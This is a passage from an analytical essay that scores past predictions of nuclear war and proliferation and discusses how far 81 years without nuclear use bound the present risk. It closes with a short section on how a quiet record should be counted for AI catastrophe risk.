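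That evidence must come from the details of the incidents, such as the orders people gave or the safeguards that failed, because the record of non-use already includes the fact that none of the incidents led to nuclear use. Anyone who chose the starting weights with the Cuban crisis in mind has already counted some of that evidence.

Near misses are very informative in some fields. Bennett gives the examples of airline safety and anesthesia, where accidents and near misses are both common enough for investigators to learn which kinds of near miss tend to precede accidents, and how often. Nuclear weapons have never been used by accident or without authorization, so we have no such cases to compare with the near misses and don't know how many near misses to expect for each disaster.

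We don't know the number of near misses either. Bennett counts 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorized use, and presumes that the true number is higher because governments have strong reasons to hide such incidents. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, although almost no documents exist. But the severity of the incidents matters at least as much as their number. The table uses Bennett's 13 and assumes that all were equally dangerous and that nuclear use could come about only through such close calls.

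| Chance that each near miss ends in nuclear use | Average annual risk | Chance that all 13 end safely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16% | 88% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 25% |
| One in three | 5.3% | 0.5% |

The same 13 incidents could have occurred in any of the three worlds. In the 5% world, nearly all of them would have to have been about as dangerous as Kennedy thought the Cuban crisis was, and it would then be very unlikely for every one to end safely. We would therefore learn more from a history of the 1983 alarm that lowered our estimate of its risk from 10% to 1% than from the discovery of another minor incident.

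Near misses can also show where the danger lies, which the number of years without nuclear use can't. The B-59 incident suggests that weapons held by isolated crews are one source of danger, and a government can address that without knowing the annual risk of use.

### One dangerous year among many safe ones

Constant risk is a simplification. If the risk varies, it could usually be low and we could still have been lucky in 1962. According to Stigler (2016) in *The Danger of False Peril*, Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, while Bunn gives his estimate as a one in three chance of nuclear war. These are different events, since a war could have begun without nuclear weapons, but we will assume that the chance of nuclear use was one in three.

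Even at Kennedy's lower figure of one in three, the risk in 1962 was terrible, but the good outcome was still twice as likely as the bad one. If the other 80 years each had a risk of 0.1%, the chance of getting through all 81 without nuclear use was 62%, compared with 44% for a constant annual risk of 1%. With even odds in 1962, it was still 46%. So the long record of non-use doesn't count against Kennedy's estimate, and a high risk in 1962 doesn't imply that ordinary years are dangerous.

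Kennedy's estimate may be too high or too low. He didn't know about B-59, and should have been more worried if he had. He also couldn't know that Khrushchev would be horrified when Fidel Castro hinted at a nuclear strike on the United States. Radchenko finds no sign in the surviving Soviet evidence of any intention to authorize a strike from Cuba, and doubts that anybody can put a number on something that didn't happen. I wouldn't go that far, since leaders have to act on some idea of the odds, but a guess made during a crisis is weak evidence.

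In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) suggests that the Cuban crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. If so, most of the danger since 1945 came in a few weeks, and the forecast depends on whether such weeks will come again. If the chance of nuclear use is 0.1% a year, the chance over a decade is 1%. If one year of that decade is as dangerous as Kennedy thought 1962 was, the chance is 34%. We can't tell from the long run of non-use which kind of decade to expect.

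The other well-known estimate comes from Russia's war in Ukraine. According to Bunn, US agencies estimated in 2022 that if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, there was a 50% chance that President Putin would use nuclear weapons. The estimate applied only under that condition, which was never met. The overall chance of nuclear use by this route also depended on how likely the threat to Crimea was. If that likelihood was 20%, for example, the overall chance was 10%.

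For the same reason, non-use in 2022 doesn't show that the agencies were too pessimistic. Kennedy at least took his gamble, whereas the situation the agencies feared never arose. Radchenko recounts that the United States saw what it took for possible preparations for nuclear use that autumn and sent the Kremlin unspecified threats and reassurances. Those messages may have prevented nuclear use, or Putin may only have been signaling.

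Suppose the risk of nuclear use was one in three in 1962, 10% in 2022 and 0.1% in each of the other 79 years. The chance of no use in all 81 years would be 55%. Someone who believes this thinks the world was in grave danger twice, but doesn't have to believe in a long series of unlikely escapes.

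## Predictions of nuclear war and proliferation scored against what happened

Kennedy's odds in 1962 and the American agencies' odds in 2022 each applied to a single crisis. Other predictions covered years or decades, and many of their deadlines have passed. There was no nuclear war, and far fewer countries built the bomb than many forecasters feared. Whether this record should cast doubt on today's worrying estimates depends on how confident the earlier predictions were.

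### Warnings with a date

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 address, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow claimed to know "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough countries made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". He predicted that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other countries would have nuclear bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

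China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within Snow's six years, but the several other countries he expected to get the bomb did not. Nobody set off a nuclear weapon except in tests between his prediction and the end of 1970. His prediction that bombs would go off failed, even though he had counted accidents as well as wartime use.

Snow was right that a constant risk adds up to near certainty if it lasts long enough, but his ten-year deadline doesn't follow from statistics alone. A 99% chance within ten years requires an annual risk of about 37%, and he gave no reason to think the risk was anywhere near that high.

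Kennedy (1963) made a more careful prediction in *The President's News Conference* of March 21. Asked about the stalled talks on a test ban, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1970 there were five, or six with Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has the bomb. India exploded a device in 1974, which brought the total to seven at most by 1975, and there are still only nine today.

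In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), John Mueller collects dozens of predictions of nuclear war and proliferation to argue that fear of nuclear weapons has been excessive. He notes that a Kennedy-era Defense Department list of 20 possible nuclear powers included Canada, Norway and Switzerland. Only a few of the 20 ever tried to get the bomb, and only China, Israel and India succeeded.

Hans Morgenthau, one of the best-known scholars of international relations, said in 1979 that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war—a strategic nuclear war". No such war has happened in the 47 years since, but Morgenthau gave no date, so his prediction could still come true. A nuclear scientist quoted in a 1974 book made a prediction that is easier to check. He expected a nuclear explosion that killed many people "once every four or five years". There have been none, whereas one every five years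 would have meant about ten by now.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the warnings shifted to terrorism. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard thought terrorists were more likely than not to carry out a nuclear attack in the United States within ten years if the world stayed "on the current path". No such attack occurred in that decade. Mueller points out that Allison had issued a similar warning in 1995, with a deadline of 2000, and that in 2006 he repeated his later forecast, still allowing ten years. The physicist Richard Garwin gave higher odds in 2007, putting the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% per year.

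None of the predicted events happened by the deadlines that have passed, but the predictions differed in strength. Snow said his was certain under a condition, Kennedy described a possibility, and Allison gave odds just above even. We can't use these predictions to judge how well experts in general have assessed the danger, because nobody asked a whole group the same questions in advance and kept all the answers.

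### Tetlock's forecasters, 25 years later

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The scoring took place after the last 25-year deadline passed in 2022. Four people in the first group and 11 in the second were experts on nuclear weapons or proliferation, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

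The forecasters in each year considered 21 countries, including Pakistan, Iran, Japan and Sweden. They estimated the chance that each would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Most forecasters took about an hour, or roughly a minute per answer. India and Pakistan met both conditions in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both years' lists and India was on one, so the event happened within 25 years in five of the 42 cases, or 12%.

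Tetlock mainly used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by giving their honest estimate.

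| Average Brier score for proliferation | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always giving the true average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always saying 0% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The experts did well. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did declare itself a nuclear power and 9% to those where it didn't. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts also beat a rule that used the true average rate, which nobody could have known at the time.

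Experts and non-experts both slightly overestimated proliferation. Over 25 years, the non-experts' average forecast was six percentage points too high and the experts' was four. Over ten years, neither group was off by more than about one point. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the experts to exaggerate more, because specialists gain importance from the danger they study. But when experts put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

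This error is much smaller than Kennedy's figures would suggest. The study is small, however, and its slow-moving questions were chosen to give the forecasters a fair chance. On a second topic, changes to national borders, the experts were no better than anyone else. Still, the study is good evidence that experts did not greatly overestimate how far nuclear weapons would spread.

### One question about nuclear war

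The 1997 group also gave the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat against a military or civilian target, which is almost exactly what wartime use means here. These were the average answers:

| Period from 1997 | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The form only allowed answers in steps of ten percentage points, so no individual could answer 5%. People were instructed to answer zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. This makes the averages rough, especially for an event this unlikely.

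The experts' answers for 10 and 100 years are consistent with a constant risk, since 5% per decade comes to 40% over a century. The non-experts gave 13% for the first decade, which would come to 75% over a century at a constant rate, but they gave 42%. They may have thought the 1990s and 2000s would be unusually dangerous and expected the risk to fall afterward, but people also tend to stay too close to their first number when they extend a forecast.

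No one used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues then asked how a nuclear war would have changed those scores. They also used a logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. Each figure averages the 10-year and 25-year forecasts, and lower is better.

| Outcome | Brier score: experts | Brier score: non-experts | Log score: experts | Log score: non-experts |
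|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war by 2022 (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

A single war would have given the non-experts a better score than the experts. An early war would have lowered the experts' score the most, because both their 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been wrong.

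The result is therefore weak evidence about which group judged the danger better. Proliferation forecasts covered many countries, and forecasters had to distinguish those that would get the bomb from those that wouldn't. Nuclear war forecasts were scored against a single outcome, and because no nuclear weapon was used, lower forecasts scored better whatever the reasoning behind them. Suppose the true chance of nuclear use in those ten years was 13%, as the non-experts thought. A forecast of 5% would still have had an 87% chance of scoring better than a forecast of 13%.

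The same problem affects another of the study's findings. People who thought nuclear deterrence was robust scored better on predictions of nuclear war than people who thought it was fragile, because they had given lower odds of war. They would have scored better even if the world had avoided war only by luck, so their scores don't show that deterrence is robust.

Accuracy on proliferation doesn't tell us whom to trust about war. People who expected more proliferation were not noticeably more likely to expect nuclear war, so we can't correct the war forecasts by subtracting the few points by which the group overestimated proliferation. Over 50 and 100 years, the experts and non-experts gave almost the same answers, so choosing between them would make little difference.

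### The Lugar survey and the 2022 tournament

In 2004 and 2005 Senator Richard Lugar polled experts on proliferation and national security. According to Williams and colleagues, the median answer from 79 respondents was a 10% chance of a nuclear attack within five years and 20% within ten. Mueller reports a ten-year average of 29%. A few high answers probably pulled the average up. Most respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out the attack.

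No attack had occurred by 2015, so the median forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the average forecast gets 0.08. These are good scores, but a forecast of 0% would have scored better.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely it was that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2024. The war in Ukraine was in its first year, and some forecasters thought the period unusually dangerous. The median forecast was 1.5% among superforecasters, 2% among the four nuclear experts who answered, and 3.3% among five specialists in existential risk. No such event occurred. The superforecasters and nuclear experts also correctly expected the number of nuclear-armed countries to stay at nine through 2024.

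The result of the war question gives little evidence about which of these groups forecast better. A 1.5% risk implies a 98.5% chance of no such attack, and a 3.3% risk implies a 96.7% chance, so the outcome favors the lower figure by about 1.02 to 1. Both groups also made forecasts for 2030, which can't be scored yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores all 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from nuclear weapons to climate technology. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Their accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to how high they estimated the long-term risks to be.

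Always predicting no change would have produced a nearly perfect record on nuclear use since 1945, but it would give no warning of the next use. The tournament had one clear example of this kind of failure, on a different subject. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. So the same people can underestimate the chance of change as well as overestimate it.

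### What the misses prove

The less likely a forecaster thought the actual outcome was, the more a failed prediction counts against them. For each forecast, the table gives the chance of a quiet period if the forecast had been right. For the two forecasts that gave a rate but no deadline, the period runs to 2026.

| Forecast | Chance of a quiet period if it was right |
|---|---|
| Certainty within ten years (Snow, 1960) | Close to 0% |
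| One deadly explosion every five years (1974) | 0.003% |
| 20% a year (Garwin, 2007) | 1.4% |
| More likely than not in ten years (Allison, 2004) | Under 50% |
| 20% in ten years (Lugar survey median, 2005) | 80% |
| 18% in 25 years (non-experts, 1997) | 82% |
| 11% in 25 years (experts, 1997) | 89% |
| 1.5% by 2024 (superforecasters, 2022) | 98.5% |

The first three were almost certainly wrong, setting aside for now the condition Snow attached. Allison's prediction is doubtful but not refuted, since an event with a 55% chance fails to happen 45% of the time. The years without nuclear use hardly count against the rest, and they favor the 1997 experts' predictions over the non-experts' by only 1.09 to 1.

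If the chance of wartime nuclear use had been 10% in each of the eight decades since 1945, there would have been a 43% chance of seeing none. At 50% per decade, that chance would have been 0.4%. Someone who predicted 50% each decade should therefore have changed their mind long ago, but someone who predicted 10% has no strong reason to.

The failed predictions don't support extremely low estimates either. Mueller lists 20 barriers to a terrorist group that tries to build and set off a nuclear bomb. If the group had a one in three chance of getting past each, its overall chance of success would be about one in 3.5 billion. Even at 50% for each barrier, which he considers generous to the terrorists, it would be less than one in a million. The absence of such an attack fits his figure, but it fits a chance of 1% almost as well. His case therefore depends on the barriers and on whether the chances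 of failing at each are independent. He concedes that they may not be entirely independent, and a group rich and competent enough to get past the first ten would presumably have better than average odds at the rest.

A long list of failed warnings is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. Allison's ten-year period and the Lugar survey's overlapped almost completely, and Garwin's began two years after the survey. If the years from 2004 to 2017 happened to be quiet, all three predictions had to miss together. Mueller could add twenty more warnings about the same years without making the list much stronger as evidence that the risk was low. The strength of the evidence depends on how much time passed, which the calculation from 81 quiet years already includes.

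### The predictions people remember

Alarming predictions are also more likely to get into such a list. People quote a failed prediction that nuclear war was certain within ten years, but hardly anyone would repeat an old estimate that put the risk at 10%. Mueller was looking for examples of exaggerated fear, so his collection can't show how common exaggeration was.

He also records some calmer predictions. In 1964 the political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued that the spread of nuclear weapons would not necessarily upset the international system, and that the cost might deter countries from building them. Before China's first test, Robert Johnson of the State Department wrote that China was "exceedingly unlikely" to use nuclear weapons first unless it came under serious attack. His forecast has held up for more than sixty years, but few people have heard of it. By contrast, John McCone,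 then director of the CIA, warned that nuclear war was "almost inevitable" unless a much stronger Western alliance met the Chinese threat.

Mueller cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who suggested that the people interested in proliferation were the ones inclined to worry about it, which would skew the predictions even before anyone chose which to quote. Public speakers who want their audience to act also have a reason to sound more certain than they are. Tetlock's forecasters had little reason to exaggerate their certainty, because he promised them anonymity and asked everyone for a number. Their modest overestimate of proliferation is therefore a better guide to expert bias than the famous quotations.

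If the false alarm of 1983 had led to a nuclear war, historians would probably quote Morgenthau as having predicted it and Rosecrance as an example of complacency, even though the quality of their reasoning would have been the same.

### Warnings that may have prevented what they foretold

Snow and Kennedy both wanted a ban on nuclear tests, and their predictions were also warnings about what they feared would happen without one. In another 1963 speech, which the Carnegie Endowment (2003) reproduces, Kennedy said that a test ban would help the nuclear powers deal with "the further spread of nuclear arms". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that August. On September 12, Kennedy told reporters that more than 90 governments had signed it.

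This makes both predictions harder to score. Snow had said what would happen without an agreement, and there was one less than three years into his ten-year period, so strictly speaking his prediction was never tested. But the treaty would have had to reduce the risk greatly to explain why what he predicted didn't happen, and it allowed underground tests and put no limit on the number of weapons. If Snow's certainty meant a risk of 37% a year, the treaty would have had to cut it to about 9% a year to give even a 50% chance of getting through to the end of 1970. It is much more likely that the risk was never close to 37%.

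Kennedy has a better defense, because he said only that there "may be" so many nuclear powers, and governments did more than sign the test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, motivated partly by fear of a world with 20 nuclear powers, opened for signature in 1968, and countries such as Sweden abandoned their nuclear weapons programs. Mueller thinks most countries would have done without the bomb anyway, because it is expensive and of little use, and that outside pressure has made a few governments want it more. Most of the countries on the Defense Department's list never tried to build one, which supports his view. But some of them may not have tried because the United States had promised to defend them, and American leaders made such promises partly to keep allies from building bombs. The warnings probably explain some of the gap between seven countries and 20, but not all of it.

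Allison's phrase "on the current path" gives him the same kind of excuse. Governments held summits in 2010, 2012 and 2014 on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, so he could say the path had changed. But as Mueller complains, nobody can say exactly what the current path was. Such a warning is useful as an argument for action but weak as a forecast, because its author can explain the result whether or not the predicted event happens.

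Respondents to the Tetlock and Lugar surveys can't excuse estimates that were too high by saying that warnings worked. They were asked what would happen, not what would happen if governments did nothing, so anyone who expected a warning to succeed should have given a lower estimate.

Even a warning that worked would be hard to recognize afterwards. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that six policies together would halve the 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. If that is right and governments adopted all six because of the survey, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 95% to 97.5%. If none then occurred by 2045, critics could call the survey alarmist, Williams and colleagues could say it had helped, and no one could tell from the outcome who was right.

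## Whether the past rate still applies

The constant-risk assumption gives the absence of nuclear use in 1947 the same weight as its absence in 2025, although only one country had nuclear weapons in 1947 and nine have them now. If the risk has changed, some of the 81 years are poor evidence about the next few decades, and a bound that relies on all of them is too tight.

### Five periods

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had the bomb, so those four years are evidence only about wars in which one side has nuclear weapons and the other does not, like the one with Iran.

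In the next 14 years the Soviet Union and the United States built up their arsenals without any treaty to limit them, and went through the Berlin and Cuban crises without a direct line between their leaders. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) dates the first agreements to 1963, when the two governments set up the hotline in June and signed the partial test ban with Britain in August.

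The period of arms control lasted about 28 years, until the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers and missile defenses but not the number of warheads. According to Woolf, deep cuts came only with the treaties of the 1980s and later, as relations improved. This makes it hard to say how much the treaties reduced the risk, because better relations could have both led to the treaties and lowered the risk.

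For the next 30 years the United States and Russia had little reason to fight each other, while India, Pakistan and North Korea tested their first weapons or openly joined the nuclear powers. The current period began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and has lasted almost five years.

The coming decades will probably resemble the current period most, but it has lasted only five years, which is a very short record. The early Cold War also had growing arsenals and a lack of limits on them, but it had two main rivals instead of today's three. During the arms control years, the superpowers were hostile and had missiles that could survive an attack, as they do now. The years after 1991 are the least similar for the great powers, but they provide nearly all the evidence about India and Pakistan.

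### Counting only the similar years

One way to use these judgments is to give each period a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 counts two years without nuclear use as one. The weights in this table are only examples.

| Period | Years | 95% upper bound from this period alone | Weight | Years counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US monopoly, 1945–1949 | 4 | 53% | 1/4 | 1 |
| Early Cold War, 1949–1963 | 14 | 19% | 1/2 | 7 |
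| Arms control, 1963–1991 | 28 | 10% | 1/2 | 14 |
| After the Cold War, 1991–2022 | 30 | 10% | 1/10 | 3 |
| Since the invasion of Ukraine | 5 | 45% | 1 | 5 |
| All | 81 | 3.6% | | 30 |

If only 30 of the 81 years are relevant, the upper bound rises from 3.6% to 9.5% a year, the solution to (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05. Laplace's rule raises the estimate for next year from 1.2% to 1/32, or 3.1%. The evidence against a high risk is also much weaker. All 81 years favor a risk of 0.1% over one of 5% by 59 to 1, but 30 years favor it by less than 5 to 1.

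The result depends heavily on the weights. Someone who gives the years after 1991 full weight would count 57 years and get a bound of 5.1%. The 45% bound for the years since 2022, like the bound for 1955, is high only because the record is so short.

Discounting old years also discards evidence that the average risk over the whole period was below 3.6%, with 95% confidence. A risk of 10% now would mean that the danger had risen to nearly three times that limit, and to about 25 times the 0.4% that the observer with three coins estimated. I think it is usually better to ask how much the risk has risen than how many old years to ignore, because people can then debate particular causes of the rise.

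The record since 2022 is too short to show whether the past rate still applies. Suppose the risk of nuclear use was 0.5% a year until 2022 and then rose to 5%. The chance of five years without use would be 77%, compared with 98% if the risk had not changed. Five such years are therefore evidence of only 1.26 to 1 against a tenfold increase. It would take about 65 years without use, counting from 2022, to reach 20 to 1.

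### What has changed

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The president of the UN General Assembly, quoted in nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), said this left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The president also said the latest review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without consensus.

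An earlier gap lasted 14 months, from the expiry of the first START treaty in December 2009 until New START took effect. Few people thought that gap was dangerous, because the two governments were on fairly good terms and wanted a new treaty. This time there are no negotiations, and Bunn says the two countries have cut off almost all dialogue. He also thinks Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because the war has weakened its conventional forces. These changes seem more worrying than the lack of treaty limits.

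China's nuclear force has more than tripled, according to Bunn, and no agreement limits it. This growth could either lower or raise the risk of use. A larger force is harder to destroy in a first strike, which by Schelling's reasoning should make both sides less tempted to attack first. But it could also make China more willing to risk a war over Taiwan, and the United States now has to plan for two large nuclear opponents at once.

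The 2025 strikes between India and Pakistan were the deepest in 50 years, according to Bunn. They are evidence both for and against applying the past rate, since the two governments went further than before and still managed to stop. But the next crisis may begin at the level of fighting where this one ended, and earlier crises provide little evidence about fighting at that level.

Bunn thinks the 2025 war with Iran greatly reduced the country's nuclear capabilities but the current war has not. He guesses that the attacks have made Iran more likely to have nuclear weapons in ten years, because they gave it more reason to want them.

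A recent agreement between the US and China may reduce the risk. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told reporters it was among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

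The agreement matters for the constant-risk assumption because people made every decision in the 81-year record. If software began to make some of those decisions, the record would be much weaker evidence about future risk. Keeping a person involved doesn't fully solve this. Bunn warns that AI could speed up battles and give leaders bad advice, so people might decide under quite different conditions from those in the record. He also thinks AI could help negotiators find ways out of a crisis.

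### The 2024 survey

Williams and colleagues asked people to estimate the current danger directly, in a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The median estimate of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 5% among the 110 experts and 1% among the 41 superforecasters, or about 0.26% and 0.05% a year. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave 10% for the same period.

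Estimates varied widely within both groups. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, so about a quarter of the experts gave estimates no higher than the typical superforecaster's. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%.

People with low estimates pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, that leaders are mostly rational, and that killing 10 million people would probably take an extended attack on large cities. Several of them thought a limited exchange was much more likely. People with estimates of 10% or more cited rivalries between nuclear powers, the collapse of treaties and more frequent nuclear threats. Those with estimates of 50% or more often mentioned President Putin, or a war started by a misunderstanding.

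Some of the reasoning was rough. One respondent put the chance at about 3% and attributed half of it to the mental health of future leaders, multiplying 38 new leaders by a 4% chance of depression and a 1% chance of a breakdown that led to a launch. Another counted about one close call a year, seems to have assumed that one year in 20 would end in disaster, and wrote this down as 5%. If so, 5% is the annual risk, and the chance over 20 years would be 64%.

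It is not clear why the experts were more worried than the superforecasters. They did not differ significantly in their views on deterrence. Among experts, 33% called it inherently fragile and 36% thought it could be robust; among superforecasters, the figures were 24% and 44%. Longer discussion might not have brought the groups closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent four months trying to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's views much.

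Both groups answered the main question between March and May 2024, before New START expired and before the fighting of 2025 and 2026. A later version of the study, an article presented at a Harvard seminar in October 2025, doesn't update the forecasts. The seminar announcement, Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), gives the same medians. The sample also has few people from the countries that worry the respondents most. Five of the experts were born in Russia and one in China, compared with 28 in the United States and 17 in Pakistan.

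### What forecasters add to the record

Laplace's rule gives 1.2% a year for any wartime use, so the estimates for a catastrophe, which is a narrower event, should be lower. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 1% chance that someone would deliberately detonate a nuclear weapon, other than in a test, before 2030, and a 1.3% chance of a detonation by a government that wrongly believed it was under attack. The superforecasters gave 0.5% and 0.1%. Adding the two chances gives a rough figure for wartime use of 2.3% for the experts and 0.6% for the superforecasters.

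Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* estimates the chance of a third event, the start of a full-scale nuclear war in 2022, at 0.35%. Its forecasters thought this was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

| Source | Event | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 81 years | Wartime use | 1.2% |
| Laplace's rule, 30 relevant years | Wartime use | 3.1% |
| Experts, 2024 | Wartime use | 0.4% |
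| Superforecasters, 2024 | Wartime use | 0.1% |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% |
| Experts, 2024 | Catastrophe | 0.26% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Catastrophe | 0.05% |

The experts' figure for wartime use is at the low end of the 0.4% to 1.1% that Davidson's repaired version of the rule gave for an exchange. Someone could reach it from a reasonable prior and the years of non-use alone. Reaching the superforecasters' 0.1% takes more, because 81 years of non-use favor 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. Either the superforecasters know something about why governments hold back, or they started with a low estimate and saw no reason in the record to change it.

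The experts' median answers don't fit together well. The median expert said a deliberate detonation before 2030 would make a catastrophe by 2045 four times as likely, which would raise the 5% estimate to 20%. If one use in five led to a catastrophe, a 5% chance of catastrophe would require a 25% chance of use over 20 years, or 1.4% a year. That is close to the rate from Laplace's rule but more than three times the 0.4% in the table. The superforecasters' answers have the same problem, since they would require about 0.8% a year instead of 0.1%. This doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because medians from different questions can come from different people, and respondents may expect more danger after 2030. Still, the 5% looks more like a general impression of danger than a chance of use multiplied by a chance of escalation.

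The forecasts also depend partly on the record of non-use. Williams and colleagues gave participants information sheets that listed the two bombings of 1945, the absence of any accidental detonation, and several counts of close calls, which ranged from one every two years to one every 24. Many participants who gave low forecasts explicitly based them on the years without use. Anyone who lowers their estimate because of the 81 years without use, and then lowers it again because superforecasters gave low forecasts, is counting much of the same evidence twice.

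A good record on other questions can't fully justify trust in these forecasts either. The Carnegie Endowment researchers point out that forecasters normally calibrate themselves by seeing how their predictions turn out, and there have been far too few nuclear uses for that. Williams and colleagues instead scored experts on how well they predicted the other experts' answers. Among the third who were worst at predicting the median forecast of catastrophe, the median forecast was 25%, compared with 2% among the best third. That seems to favor the experts who gave lower estimates, but those who were better at predicting answers about particular events by 2030 generally gave higher estimates of catastrophe.

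Forecasters can judge how particular events would change the risk, which the record of non-use doesn't show. The median respondent in both groups thought that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed over 500 people in a year would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe. Respondents expected most of the smaller changes they considered to have little effect. The median respondent would not have changed the forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, although submarines are central to deterrence theory.

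The same approach gives a rough idea of how much the Shenzhen agreement could reduce the risk. The survey described a more detailed policy, in which the five permanent members of the Security Council would jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and suspend the most dangerous uses. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster 7%. The Shenzhen agreement involves only two governments and has no published details, so it would probably reduce the risk by less.

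These conditional answers also suggest that the danger may be spread unevenly across possible futures. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3. A starting estimate of 5% would then rise to 11.5% with an invasion and fall to 2.8% without one. More than half of the expected risk would come from the invasion scenario, and a single average rate for the next 20 years would describe neither case well.

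## What a quiet run of AI could show while capability keeps rising

A nuclear warhead built today does much the same thing as one built in 1970, but AI systems gain new abilities every few months. It is therefore even harder to assume a constant risk for AI than for nuclear weapons. If the record starts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it covers four years without an AI catastrophe, using the same threshold of at least 10 million deaths. If each year were a trial with the same risk, the 95% upper bound on that risk would be 53% a year, compared with 3.6% for the 81 years without nuclear use.

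### Years, model generations, conversations or hours

Counting model generations instead of years makes the record only slightly longer. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a development method whose first *n* products all met a very high safety standard. If we start from ignorance about the method, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next product will meet it too. After ten safe generations of AI models, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh was unsafe. They think even such an estimate is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A generation could also have been unsafe without causing a catastrophe.

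Counting conversations gives a far larger sample. If people have had, say, 100 billion conversations with AI systems without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 100 billion on the chance of catastrophe per conversation. If they have another 100 billion next year, that bound still allows an average of three catastrophes.

Conversations aren't independent trials either, because millions of them are with copies of the same model, which share its flaws. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the effect of such dependence, using a nuclear reactor's protection system as an example. However many tests the software passes without failure, a cautious assessor's confidence that it meets the required failure rate never exceeds about θ/(θ + φ). Here θ is the probability, before testing, that the software has no faults, and φ represents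 the assessor's doubt that the tests are independent. If θ is 10% and φ is 5%, the limit is about 67%.

Hours of autonomous work are probably the best unit to count, since a system that works unsupervised for hours has more opportunity to do serious harm than one that answers a question. But most of those hours carry little risk. An agent that spends an hour tidying a spreadsheet has almost no chance of causing a disaster, and counting that hour as a full trial repeats the mistake of giving 17 low-risk crises the same weight as three dangerous ones.

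### Common failures and rare ones

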